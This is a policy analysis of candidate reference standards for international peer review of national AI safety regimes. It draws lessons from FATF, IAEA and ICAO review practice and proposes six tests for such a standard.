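# Candidate reference standards for peer review of national AI safety regimes

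## Peer review between states and the standard it needs

In peer review between states, officials or experts from other states examine one state's laws and practice and issue findings but no penalties. Governments have used it for decades on economic policy, foreign aid, bribery, human rights and nuclear safety. Since 2023, several authors have proposed something similar for the rules states use to try to keep advanced AI safe. Reviewers would need a reference standard, an agreed text against which to measure a state's regime, and the choice of text is far from obvious.

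The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, uses peer review more than anyone else, and the usual definition comes from its legal directorate. Pagani's *Peer Review* (2002) defines the practice as the "systematic examination and assessment of the performance of a State by other States". The aim is to help that state make better policy, learn from what works elsewhere and meet the standards it has agreed to. Bao and Hall's *Peer Review and the Global Anti-Corruption Conventions* uses the same definition and repeats Pagani's point that the process is non-adversarial and relies heavily on mutual trust.

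A later chapter that draws on Pagani's study, the OECD's *L'examen par les pairs* (2003), describes the usual course of a review. The country first assesses itself and answers a questionnaire, which is sometimes very detailed. Examiners from other countries and secretariat staff then question its authorities, visit if they think it necessary, and may hear from interest groups, civil society and academics. The secretariat drafts a report. All the members discuss the draft in a plenary meeting and adopt it, usually by consensus, which lets the country under review influence the final wording.

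Some peer reviews happen only when a state asks for one, as with the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) reviews of national nuclear regulators. A voluntary scheme is easier to start, but the states with the weakest regimes can stay out of it. Mutual evaluation is stricter because every member is reviewed in turn against the same reference standard. The term comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. The United Nations' human rights reviews also cover every member state, and the UNCSD Secretariat's *Lessons from the Peer Review Mechanism* (2011), a UN brief on how such reviews work, attributes states' acceptance of them largely to that universality.

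### Inspection, certification and ranking

Inspectors establish facts at a particular place, such as whether a plant holds the material its operator declared. The OECD distinguishes peer review from this kind of fact-finding because peer reviewers also judge how well a state is performing, and they may do so without visiting. Peer review also involves a dialogue in which the examiners can press for answers, unlike the work of bodies that only collect and analyse states' reports.

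Certification produces a status that others act on. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, give forestry as an example: certification bodies audit firms against the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council, and wood from certified firms can fetch a higher price. In aviation, certification and review are harder to separate. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits each state's system for overseeing its airlines and publishes the results, but the audit itself carries no penalty. The United States aviation regulator separately assesses countries against the same ICAO standards, and if a country falls short, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the US.

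Some OECD reviews have ranked states, and the OECD counts league tables among the things that can make peer pressure effective. But it says the rules must be clear and the countries must have accepted them. Otherwise the exercise can turn into a diplomatic quarrel over places in the table. This is a good reason to settle the reference standard before reviewers grade any state.

Sources disagree over whether peer review is about compliance. The UNCSD Secretariat denied that it is a compliance mechanism and warned against fault-finding, while Bao and Hall treat it as a way to monitor and encourage compliance with treaties. Their positions are closer than they sound, since the Secretariat also concedes in its brief that a review can promote compliance without enforcing it. Conzelmann (2023), in *Peer reviews*, distinguishes two ways OECD reviews bring national policy into line with international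 standards: governments learn from one another, or they feel pressure from their peers and the public. In both cases, reviewers need a prior idea of what good policy is.

### The kinds of text that reviewers use

OECD reviews vary widely in procedure, but the OECD finds the same four elements in all of them: a founding act; an agreed set of principles, standards and criteria; designated actors; and a procedure leading to a final result. The second element is the reference standard. The chapter follows Pagani's study in distinguishing three kinds of reference standard.

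Recommendations and guidelines are the most common standards for peer review between states. Reviewers check whether a country has applied them, and can also ask whether its measures make sense and fit with its other policies. The OECD reviews countries this way in education, energy, economic policy and several other fields.

Specific indicators and targets, often numerical, lend themselves better to measurement. Reviews of environmental performance, regulatory reform and development aid use them.

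When the principles are legally binding, the review checks whether states keep their obligations. Two OECD codes, for example, bind members to free up capital movements and certain cross-border transactions. Members can hold reservations to the codes, and a committee examines each country's reservations with the aim of narrowing them over time. Article 12 of the OECD's convention against bribing foreign officials goes further by requiring the parties to run a programme of systematic follow-up.

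One review can mix all three, as when environmental reviewers measured countries against an OECD strategy, numerical targets, and national and international law. The standard also grows over time, because recommendations from one round become part of what reviewers check in the next.

A reference standard for AI need not be a treaty. Peer reviews ordinarily use guidelines, so being voluntary does not rule out most AI safety texts. Vagueness and breadth are more serious problems. The African Peer Review Mechanism, through which members of the African Union review one another's governance, covers democracy, economic management, corporate governance and socio-economic development. The UNCSD Secretariat counted 88 pages and 183 indicators in its self-assessment questionnaire and called the process "substantively onerous and politically complex". Bao and Hall give the number of indicators as 91.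 Keeping reviews comparable also takes some maintenance. The OECD uses a written analytical framework for its reviews of aid donors, which the donor countries' committee approves for two years at a time, so that reviewers assess each member on the same components.

In the fight against corruption, states agreed on a standard before they agreed on how to review each other against it. The UN Convention against Corruption, whose articles reviewers would apply, opened for signature in December 2003, but its parties agreed on a peer review only in 2009, at Doha. Bao and Hall recount that the states quarrelled over how intrusive the review should be: whether reviewers could visit, whether reports would become public, and whether civil society could take part.

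### The parts of a national AI safety regime

Reviewers would examine a national AI safety regime, meaning a state's laws, authorities, powers, staff, testing capacity and enforcement practice for severe risks from advanced AI. A state can have some of these without the others, so reviewers have to assess each one separately.

The law sets developers' duties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sorts these into four groups: to notify the government before a very large training run, to describe their physical and cyber security, to report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and to share the results of safety tests. An authority has to oversee those duties, with powers to demand documents, access a model or delay its release, and with staff who can understand what developers tell them. Testing capacity is the state's ability to evaluate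 a model itself instead of relying on the developer's evaluations. Through incident reporting, the authority learns of failures, including those after release. Enforcement is what the authority has actually done when a company failed to meet its duties.

Reviewers can assess both technical compliance, which is whether a country has the laws, institutions and powers that the reference standard calls for, and effectiveness, which is whether these produce the intended results. A country with a well-drafted statute but too few officials to carry it out might do well on technical compliance but badly on effectiveness.

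The regimes now in place differ most in their powers and penalties:

- **European Union.** Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The Commission can evaluate models itself, and since August 2026 it can fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
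- **US states.** California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework (a policy on which model capabilities would require which safeguards) and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the Act sets up no testing body.
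- **China.** Under interim measures of 2023, providers of generative AI services that could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Content and public order weigh heavily in these rules, and a reviewer would have to decide how much of the machinery counts towards severe risks.
- **South Korea.** The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts safety duties on developers of models above a set amount of training compute. Its fines stop at 30 million won, a trivial sum for such a developer.
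- **Japan.** The AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate and give guidance but carries no penalties. Japan does have an AI safety institute.

Japan, South Korea and the EU's AI Office all belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes). Testing capacity is therefore one area where officials already deal with their counterparts.

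Reviewers examining the United States would need a rule for crediting California's law, which is not federal. Regimes also change. The American entry in Belfield's 2024 survey rested on Executive Order 14110, which tied extra scrutiny to the computing power used in training, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### Three proposals for reviewing these regimes

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than firms or AI projects. It would examine whether a state has written the international standards into its statutes and can reliably enforce them, probably with an assessment of outcomes modelled on the FATF's. Participating states would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. Certification could also require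 a state to enact these trade restrictions. The trade sanctions make this scheme harsher than peer review, but the examination is much the same.

The text for that examination does not exist yet. Under the proposal, the new organisation would write it with national regulators. The suggested timetable allows six months after a summit to agree the regime's structure and explicitly leaves the standards for separate work. Trager and colleagues suggest that the standards might require states to license the development and deployment of models above a compute threshold, the firms that train such models, and large data centres. Their example threshold of 10^24 floating-point operations (the usual measure of computing work) is out of date, since it is well below the 2 × 10^25 that Belfield gives for GPT-4, released in 2023, though they expected the figure to need adjusting. The licensing requirements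 themselves have aged better, because each is something that a government must do.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, came closer to proposing actual peer review. Its paper *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, from about 2023 judging by its references, describes a forum under the G20 that would work through non-binding rules. Domestic regulators would undergo peer review modelled on that of the FATF and the Financial Stability Board, through which the large economies coordinate financial regulation. The forum would rely mainly on political pressure for compliance, though investors and businesses might also pull back from states that fell short.

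Reviewers in the forum would apply "commonly set terms", which the members have yet to write. Companies above a compute threshold would vote alongside governments, with the states' combined vote worth twice the companies'. A state's share would rise with the number of such companies on its territory. Companies would therefore help write the terms by which the forum judged their own regulators, and the governments with the most AI companies to protect would have the most votes. SCSP proposes a committee of academics and civil society as a counterweight, but the committee would have only an advisory role.

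Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would monitor projects, meaning firms and facilities such as large computing clusters, and might in time inspect data centres, whereas the organisation that Trager and colleagues want would monitor jurisdictions. Belfield calls the difference a spectrum, and his own design supports that description, because states without a regulatory regime certified by the agency would lose the right to import advanced chips, and somebody would have to examine those regimes.

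Belfield expects the text of the standard to accumulate from practice. Safety institutes would agree on the steps for a given kind of evaluation and put them into their domestic regimes, which would make those steps a standard. The AI summits would harmonise the rest. He points to the Seoul summit in May 2024, where governments undertook to identify the thresholds at which risks from a model would become severe and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. This was a plan to produce criteria, so a reviewer could not have applied it as it stood.

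All three proposals therefore put the review, or the body that runs it, before the text, whereas the anti-corruption states had their text first. Governments that wanted to start sooner would have to consider existing texts. The best-known international texts on AI safety are the Hiroshima code (the G7's 2023 code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI) and the Seoul commitments (which AI companies made at the same summit in May 2024). Both place their duties on companies, while a peer review examines states. If a company that signed at Seoul never publishes its safety framework, the company has broken its commitment, but its home government hasn't, even if it has no law requiring such a framework and no official whose job is to read one.

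## How the FATF Recommendations and the IAEA Safety Standards are used in reviews

Money-laundering reviewers face the same difficulty, because they examine states, while banks do most of the work of keeping criminal money out. The FATF deals with this by wording its rules as duties of countries. Under its Recommendation on customer due diligence, countries should require banks to check who their customers are. A country therefore has to pass a law making it illegal for banks to skip these checks, give a supervisor power over the banks and see that they comply. A country without such a law falls short of the Recommendation, even if all its banks make the checks anyway.

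### From 40 Recommendations to a list of things to check

The FATF's reference standard consists of 40 Recommendations. They cover subjects such as making money laundering a crime, supervising banks, tracing who owns companies and helping foreign prosecutors. Most are a few paragraphs long. Many have an interpretive note, which is part of the standard and gives details such as how a bank should try to identify the person who owns or controls a company.

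FATF assessors work from a separate document, the Methodology. It splits each Recommendation into numbered criteria to verify in the country's laws, powers or procedures. It also sets out 11 results that a working system should produce. The FATF adopted the current edition in 2022, began evaluating countries under it in 2024 and last amended it in June 2026, according to its *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* (2022).

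The FATF has about 40 members, but by its count more than 200 countries and jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Nine regional bodies, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank also use the FATF Methodology to assess countries, so the criteria are the same across regions even though the assessors differ.

### Ratings for laws and ratings for results

For technical compliance, assessors give a country one rating per Recommendation. They rate it compliant if there are no shortcomings, largely compliant if the shortcomings are minor, partially compliant if they are moderate and non-compliant if they are major. The top two ratings count as satisfactory. Assessors have to judge how much each gap matters in that country rather than just adding up the criteria it has met. Weak rules for diamond dealers would count for more in Belgium, where the FATF considers dealers a high-risk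 sector, than in a country with no diamond trade.

A country also receives 11 ratings for effectiveness, one for each "Immediate Outcome". A high rating means that the country achieves the outcome to a very large extent and needs only minor improvements. A substantial rating means that it achieves the outcome to a large extent and needs moderate improvements. A moderate rating means that it achieves the outcome only to some extent and needs major improvements. A low rating means that it achieves almost none of the outcome and needs fundamental improvements.

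A ratings table from the FATF (2026) covers the seven evaluations published under the 2022 Methodology by late May: Austria, Belgium, Italy, Latvia, Malaysia, Serbia and Singapore. The right-hand column below shows how many of these countries reached a high or substantial level on each outcome.

| | Immediate Outcome, in brief | High or substantial, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authorities understand the risks and coordinate their response | 5 |
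| 2 | International cooperation delivers information, evidence and action against criminals | 4 |
| 3 | Supervisors oversee banks and virtual-asset firms, which apply the rules and report suspicions | 6 |
| 4 | Supervisors do the same for non-financial businesses and professions, which also apply the rules | 1 |
| 5 | Criminals cannot misuse companies and trusts, and authorities can find out who owns them | 3 |
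| 6 | Authorities use financial intelligence in their investigations | 5 |
| 7 | Authorities investigate and prosecute money laundering, with dissuasive sanctions | 3 |
| 8 | Authorities confiscate the proceeds of crime | 4 |
| 9 | Authorities investigate and prosecute terrorist financing, with dissuasive sanctions | 6 |
| 10 | Terrorists cannot raise, move or use funds, or abuse non-profit organisations | 2 |
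| 11 | People spreading weapons of mass destruction cannot raise, move or use funds | 4 |

The 2013 edition combined outcomes 3 and 4 in one rating, which covered the supervision of both financial firms and non-financial businesses. The FATF separated them to get a clearer view of each, and the first results show a difference between the two. Six of the seven countries supervise financial firms reasonably well, but only Singapore does the same for non-financial businesses.

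The country must show assessors that its system works, so record-keeping matters a good deal. FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) gave Belgium only a moderate rating for international cooperation, although its authorities gave foreign counterparts high-quality support. Belgium lacked full data from its public prosecutors, particularly outside Brussels, and so could not demonstrate that it cooperated systematically. A moderate rating can therefore reflect weak practice, weak statistics or both.

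Most of the outcomes the FATF rates describe what authorities do, such as investigating, prosecuting and confiscating, and none measures how much money criminals still launder. The FATF's effectiveness ratings are closer to a measure of results than a review of the laws alone, but they fall short of measuring the harm itself.

### One standard for all, and no deference on risk

The Methodology applies the same standard to every country. Assessors may weigh a shortcoming by its importance in the country, and a country may apply lighter measures where it can show that the risks are low, but poor countries must meet the same Recommendations as rich ones. This keeps ratings comparable and prevents governments from negotiating their own terms before a review. It also means that some countries receive low ratings on almost every outcome. In the least developed countries, assessors rated 84% of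 the outcomes they examined as low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

A long list of failings is not much help to a government with few trained officials. In October 2026, the FATF's members agreed to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries that would prioritise the reforms with the greatest effect, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*. The FATF said that it would not change its standards, so the new approach affects how assessors examine these countries and what they recommend next.

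Much in the FATF system depends on a country's risks, including how strict a bank's checks should be and where supervisors should send their inspectors. A government that underestimated its risks could use the mistake to justify weak controls. Under the Methodology, assessors can therefore start from the country's own risk assessment but should not accept it uncritically. They can use other credible sources and need not adopt the assessment's conclusions, but they have to explain where they disagree.

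FATF assessors do not have to accept a country's own view of its risks. In Belgium, they found the country's understanding of risk generally satisfactory and its national risk analyses regularly updated, but found that it did not understand the risks of virtual assets, such as cryptocurrencies, well enough. They also noted that Belgium had not named any authority to license or supervise the firms that deal in them. Governments disagree about whether AI poses severe risks at all, so a reviewer of AI safety regimes who had to accept the state's own risk assessment might have very little left to review.

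### Customer due diligence, from the text to a rating

Recommendation 10 sets out four kinds of check that countries must require of financial institutions:

- identify the customer and verify the identity from reliable, independent sources;
- identify the beneficial owner, meaning the human being who ultimately owns or controls the customer, and take reasonable steps to verify who that is;
- understand what the business relationship is for;
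- keep watching the relationship and its transactions for as long as it lasts.

Banks must make the checks when they take on a customer, when a one-off transaction is above 15,000 dollars or euros, when they suspect money laundering, and when they doubt what a customer told them earlier. The country must put the basic duty in a law, but it can put the details in other rules that it can enforce.

When a customer is a company, the interpretive note sets out how a bank should look for the beneficial owner. The bank first looks for people with a controlling ownership interest (the note's example is a 25% stake). If that leaves doubt, it looks for people who control the company by other means. It may name the company's senior manager instead only if it finds nobody in either step.

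The 2013 Methodology divides FATF Recommendation 10, on customer due diligence, into 20 criteria. Under criterion 10.5, assessors check whether the country requires financial institutions to identify beneficial owners and take reasonable measures to verify their identity. This turns a broad policy aim (banks should know their customers) into a question a lawyer can answer from the country's legislation.

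In 2016, American banks had no general duty to identify and verify the beneficial owners of companies that opened accounts with them. JD Supra, a legal publisher, lists this gap among the deficiencies that FATF's evaluation of the United States found. The evaluation, *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (December 2016), rated the country partially compliant on Recommendation 10.

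FATF assessors count only measures in force by the end of their visit to the country. The law firm Davis Polk (2016) pointed out that the evaluation of the United States published in December described the system as it stood in January and February, while the Treasury issued its final rule on due diligence and beneficial ownership in May. The rule filled a gap identified in the evaluation but came too late to improve the rating. This cutoff stops countries from earning credit for drafts and promises, though it may seem unfair to a government about to fix a problem.

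The United States could apply for a new rating once the rule was in force, and in March 2020 the FATF raised its rating on Recommendation 10 to largely compliant. Its other ratings did not change. According to the follow-up report (FATF, 2020), they included four of non-compliant, three on non-financial businesses and one on the ownership of companies. A new evaluation of the United States is due for publication in December 2026.

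Anyone who doubts the US rating can trace it to the criterion, then to the Recommendation and the duty missing from US law. The government could dispute how the assessors read its rules, but it could hardly say that it did not know the criteria.

### Good laws and moderate results

A compliant rating on Recommendation 10, which covers customer due diligence, is weak evidence of what a country's banks do in practice. In 2025 the FATF rated Belgium compliant on customer due diligence, supervisors' powers and sanctions, but gave it only a moderate rating on the outcome that covers the supervision of financial firms and the firms' own checks. Belgium's financial supervisors very rarely used their power to impose administrative sanctions. When they did, they published the decisions anonymously or hardly at all, so other firms learned little from them. Virtual-asset firms had no supervisor.

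Belgium is not unusual. The *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022), the FATF's summary of its reviews, found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the 40 Recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. The figure for effectiveness was 21%, according to CoinGeek, a digital-currency news site. A&O Shearman's *Financial Action Task Force Publishes Report on Effectiveness of FATF Standards* (2022) lists some of the weak points: non-financial businesses that did not understand their risks, poor transparency about company ownership, and trouble investigating and prosecuting launderers.

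The 76% is probably an average across countries and Recommendations. It can hardly be the share of countries that meet all 40 Recommendations, since only one of the seven countries in the newer table does. Even so, the gap of 55 percentage points is too large to be explained by how the average was calculated.

The newer evaluations show the same gap in individual countries. These totals again come from the FATF's ratings table of May 2026:

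| Country | Recommendations rated compliant or largely compliant, out of 40 | Outcomes rated high or substantial, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 39 | 3 |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 |
| Italy | 36 | 8 |
| Latvia | 39 | 10 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 |
| Singapore | 38 | 7 |

Together, the seven countries have satisfactory ratings on 93% of the Recommendations and 56% of the outcomes. Austria and Latvia both score 39 on their laws, but Latvia does well on ten outcomes and Austria on three. A review of their laws alone would have missed this difference.

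The seven countries are a small, mostly European group, and none received a low rating on any outcome, so they don't represent the world as a whole. Different assessors may also explain some of the difference between Austria and Latvia, since the FATF evaluated Austria and MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's anti-money-laundering body, evaluated Latvia. But the gap between laws and results also appears within single evaluations, where one team rated both. Malaysia has no low ratings on the 40 Recommendations and still needs major improvements on five outcomes.

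Canada's evaluation, published on 29 September 2026, shows that problems with supervision can appear in both sets of ratings. FATF's *Canada* rates the country largely compliant on customer due diligence, but Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) reports that it was only partially compliant on the regulation and supervision of financial institutions and received moderate ratings on five of the 11 outcomes.

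A review that measured only laws would thus have missed most of what was wrong in these countries. It would also let governments improve their scores by passing statutes, which costs less than hiring inspectors and taking banks to court. Assessing technical compliance is still useful, because a supervisor cannot fine a bank without a legal power to do so, and assessors can check for that power quickly and with little room for argument. Rating effectiveness takes more work and judgement, and assessors cannot do it without cases, statistics and interviews.

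### Consequences, and three decades of revision

The Recommendations are not a treaty, so ignoring them does not in itself break international law, although some of them repeat duties that states already have under UN conventions and Security Council resolutions. The pressure to follow them comes from the consequences of a bad evaluation. Under procedures that the FATF (2022) amended in June 2026, countries have three years to deal with the deficiencies, after which they automatically face measures that can include public criticism. Belgium went into "enhanced follow-up" with a list of actions to complete in that time, while Canada went into ordinary follow-up.

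The FATF also publicly names the countries with the most serious failings. Its "grey list" covers countries that have agreed to an action plan and are under increased monitoring, and its "black list" covers high-risk countries. In October 2026, the FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list after they completed their plans. Banks elsewhere treat business from listed countries with more suspicion, so the findings of a peer review can cost a state money even though the reviewers impose no fine.

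None of these arrangements existed when the reviews began. The G7 set up the FATF at its Paris summit in 1989, and the FATF issued its first 40 Recommendations in April 1990. They dealt with drug money and left countries a lot of room. Even under the 1996 revision, a country could impose the duty to identify customers through self-regulatory agreements among financial institutions. The current text does not allow this for the basic duty. The FATF widened the standard to other serious crimes in 1996, added separate recommendations on terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001, and merged everything into the present 40 in 2012.

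FATF members started to evaluate one another in the early 1990s, but assessors had no common methodology until the FATF, the IMF and the World Bank agreed on one in 2002. They updated it in 2004, after another revision of the Recommendations. At that stage, assessors gave each Recommendation a single rating that combined the state of the law with how well it worked. The 2013 edition of the methodology introduced separate ratings for effectiveness, 23 years after the first Recommendations.

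The FATF plans to finish its current round of evaluations in six years, down from an average of ten for earlier rounds. It decides which countries to assess first based on the time since their last evaluation, their level of risk, and the size of their economy and financial sector.

### The IAEA's three layers

The IAEA ranks its Safety Standards by authority. The Safety Fundamentals, a single short volume from 2006, are at the top and contain ten principles. One principle gives the main responsibility for safety to the operator of a facility. Another calls for an effective legal and governmental framework, including an independent regulator. The principles therefore state the government's duties separately, so nobody has to infer them from the operator's.

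The Safety Requirements rank below the Fundamentals and set out what governments, regulators and operators "shall" do. The Safety Guides, the lowest level, use "should" to recommend ways of meeting the requirements. A country may choose another method if it provides the same level of safety. Committees of national experts draft the texts, and member states comment on them. The IAEA's Board of Governors then approves the Fundamentals and the Requirements.

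*Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (GSR Part 1) is the most important volume for reviews of regulators. It has 36 requirements. The government must set up a regulatory body in law, give it enough staff and money, and keep it effectively independent of anyone with a stake in its decisions. The regulator must authorise facilities, review safety, carry out inspections, enforce requirements, and explain its decisions to the public. One requirement obliges governments to take part in international peer reviews.

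The IAEA also developed this text in stages. Its first safety standard, in 1958, was about handling radioisotopes. A code on how governments should organise the regulation of nuclear power plants followed in 1978. In 2000 the IAEA published one set of requirements for the legal and governmental side of nuclear, radiation, waste and transport safety. GSR Part 1 replaced those requirements in 2010, and the IAEA revised it in 2016, partly in response to the 2011 Fukushima accident.

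### The Integrated Regulatory Review Service

The IAEA began sending teams to review national regulators in 1989. Since 2006 it has used the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), which covers a country's legal framework as well as its regulator. Once a state has asked for a review, its regulator assesses itself against questions drawn from the requirements and sends the team the results, with a plan for fixing the problems it found. IAEA staff and senior regulators from other countries then visit, typically for up to two weeks, to interview officials and observe inspections. A follow-up mission a few years later checks what the country has done since.

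Mission reports have a fixed layout that ties each finding to the standard. The team describes what it observed, gives the number and wording of the passage it relied on under the heading "basis", and then makes a numbered recommendation or suggestion. Teams make recommendations where a country has missed a requirement or met it only in part, and suggestions where it could do something better. They also record good practices that other regulators might learn from.

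The IAEA mission to Japan in January 2016 found that the legal framework for inspections gave the Nuclear Regulation Authority too little flexibility, and that its inspectors needed a formal right of free access to every facility at any time. It recommended that the government change the framework. The corresponding standard, paragraph 4.52 of GSR Part 1, requires that inspectors have free access to any facility or activity at any time, within the limits of safe operation. Japan amended its law in 2017, and a new inspection system took effect in April 2020.

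The Safety Standards bind the IAEA in its own operations, and they bind states only in operations that the IAEA assists. They do not bind the state under review, so Japan had no legal duty to act on the recommendation. EU law, however, requires member states to assess their nuclear regulators at least every ten years and to invite an international peer review, for which they commonly use the IRRS.

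IRRS teams give no ratings. Their reports include a warning against comparing countries by the number of recommendations, because missions differ in scope and a long list may only reflect a thorough review. This makes it easier for a regulator to be candid about its weaknesses, but outsiders cannot readily tell from a report whether a country's system is good, mediocre or dangerous.

A precise standard also does not guarantee a rigorous review. When an earlier IRRS team visited Japan in 2007, the nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The requirements then in force already called for regulators to be effectively independent, but the team accepted that this one was and only suggested that legislation could make its independence clearer. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a commission set up by Japan's parliament blamed the accident on collusion between the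 government, the regulators and the plant's operator. The 2007 reviewers seem to have relied too heavily on the formal arrangements and on officials' accounts of how they worked.

### Scores in aviation

ICAO's safety audits are based on a treaty and produce a numerical score. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, ICAO adopts international standards for aviation, and a state that does not follow one must notify ICAO of the difference. Auditors examine eight elements of the state's oversight system, including its legislation, technical staff, licensing, surveillance and handling of safety problems. They ask a long list of standard questions, each linked to the relevant ICAO provisions, and the percentage of satisfactory answers is the state's "effective implementation" score. The audits began in the mid-1990s as a voluntary programme with confidential results, and became mandatory for all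 member states in 1999. The score is easier to compare than a set of FATF ratings, but a state can score well overall despite a single dangerous gap. ICAO therefore has a separate category, the "significant safety concern", for failings that pose an immediate risk, and it can publish one whatever the state's score.

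## Six tests for a reference standard

The FATF Recommendations and the IAEA Safety Standards share several features that make them usable in reviews. Those features suggest six tests for any text that might serve as a reference standard for AI:

1. **Addressee.** Does the text place duties on states? If it places them on companies, can reviewers convert them into duties on states?
2. **Checkability.** Would two teams with the same evidence reach the same finding?
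3. **Coverage.** Does the text reach every part of a national AI safety regime, and the severe risks from advanced AI?
4. **Results.** Does it set out what an effective regime achieves?
5. **Acceptance.** Have the states under review agreed to let others measure them by it?
6. **Upkeep.** Does some body own the text, interpret it and revise it?

The six tests are an inference from FATF and IAEA practice, and neither organisation has issued them as a list. The FATF's first text covered only drug money and had no methodology for assessors, so it would have failed several of them. An AI text that fails one or two tests could still be worth starting with if someone can fix it.

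### Reasons and near misses

The addressee matters because a peer review ends in recommendations to a government, which can act only within its powers. A text can name states and still not quite meet this test, as the FATF's did when it let countries leave customer identification to agreements among banks. An AI text under which governments should "encourage" developers to test their models would have the same weakness, because a government could comply just by publicly urging them to do so.

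Checkability protects the state under review from the opinions of the particular team assigned to it. The FATF (2022) Methodology, as updated in February 2024, lists the elements of its more complex criteria separately, and assessors look for each one before deciding whether the country meets the criterion. Weighing the gaps still takes judgement, so assessors have to label each part of the financial sector as highly, moderately or less important and give their reasons in the report. The FATF relies on reviews of the reports as well as on the wording of its criteria. Its members adopted the reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026, but the FATF (2026) postponed publication until after a further review of their quality and consistency.

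The IAEA's requirement that a nuclear regulator be effectively independent comes close to passing this test, because its meaning is roughly clear. Yet the 2007 reviewers accepted that Japan's regulator was independent, and a parliamentary commission later found collusion. The commission had evidence from an accident that happened after the review, but the wording also allowed one reviewer to study the organisation chart and another to ask who deferred to whom. The drafters of an AI text could try out their wording by giving two teams the same file on one country and comparing the findings.

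Without full coverage, a state could do well in a review while its weakest part went unexamined. The FATF Recommendations name the financing of weapons of mass destruction as a risk but cover only part of it. Only four of the 40 Recommendations deal with the subject, and countries must assess only the risk that someone will breach, evade or fail to apply certain financial sanctions. A network that supplied a weapons programme without involving anyone under those sanctions could fall outside the review. An AI text could have the same gap if its preamble mentioned catastrophic misuse but its duties concerned only the labelling of AI-generated content.

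Trager and colleagues deliberately leave a gap of this kind by excluding AI built under a state's direct authority for purposes such as military or intelligence work. They expect arms control to be slower and harder, and think civilian rules could be a testing ground for military ones. States would probably accept the narrower scope more readily, but a good review would be no evidence that a government handled its own most dangerous systems safely.

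Coverage also depends on whose laws count. The FATF considers all relevant measures adopted by national governments, provinces or bodies such as the EU. It assesses EU members individually, reuses standard wording for the EU rules they share, and addresses its recommendations to the country under review. Reviewers examining the United States could likewise credit California's law and record a gap for any developer it doesn't cover.

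The FATF's evaluations support a results test because they have found good laws alongside only moderate results. Despite its name, ICAO's "effective implementation" score falls just short of passing this test because it measures how well a state oversees aviation, not how safely its airlines fly. Final results are even harder to measure for AI because the worst outcomes are rare, so a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence of a good regime. A usable standard would probably have to describe intermediate results, such as developers finding dangerous capabilities before release or the authority learning of serious incidents in time to limit the harm.

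States under review must have accepted the text, because a government that never agreed to it can dismiss a bad finding as somebody else's opinion. They must also accept its use in reviews. States that had accepted the UN Convention against Corruption still argued over how to review one another against it. States need not have written the text themselves, since most of the jurisdictions committed to the FATF's standards are not FATF members.

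Upkeep requires somebody to settle disputes over meaning as well as publish new editions. The FATF revised its text six years before it gave assessors a common methodology. Even a small change of wording can alter what countries have to do. In the FATF's February 2024 text, simplified checks on lower-risk customers "may be permitted". A year later, the FATF changed the standard so that countries should allow and encourage them. A government that had only tolerated such checks now had to explain why it did not encourage them.

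### Converting duties on companies into duties on states

The best-known AI texts place their duties on companies, so they can pass the addressee test only through conversion, which means rewriting a company's duty as a duty on the state to require, check and enforce it. Conversion has four steps, shown here for a bank's duty to identify its customers and an AI developer's duty to report serious incidents.

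| Step | Banks identify customers | Developers report incidents |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires the conduct | A statute obliges banks to identify every customer | A statute obliges developers to report serious incidents by a deadline |
| An authority has power to check it | A supervisor can examine a bank's files and penalise it | An authority can demand records and penalise the developer |
| The authority does check, and acts | The supervisor inspects banks and punishes failures | The authority compares reports with other evidence and pursues missing ones |
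| The result follows | Banks know their customers and turn criminals away | The authority learns of incidents in time to limit the harm |

The first two steps belong to technical compliance and the other two to effectiveness. A state can stop at any step. Belgium's financial supervisors reached the second, with satisfactory powers to impose sanctions, but they very rarely used them.

For technical compliance, FATF assessors consider whether the available sanctions range widely enough to suit small and large breaches, from a written warning to the loss of a licence. For effectiveness, they consider whether the sanctions authorities have actually imposed made offenders comply and deterred others. South Korea's maximum fine of 30 million won would look weak for a large AI developer on technical compliance alone, even if the authorities imposed it for every breach.

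The FATF already converts duties in this way. Some of its Recommendations state what financial institutions "should" do, others what they "should be required to" do, and others what countries "should ensure". In its criteria, the FATF replaces all three wordings with "Financial institutions should be required", so in each case the assessor checks whether the country imposes the duty.

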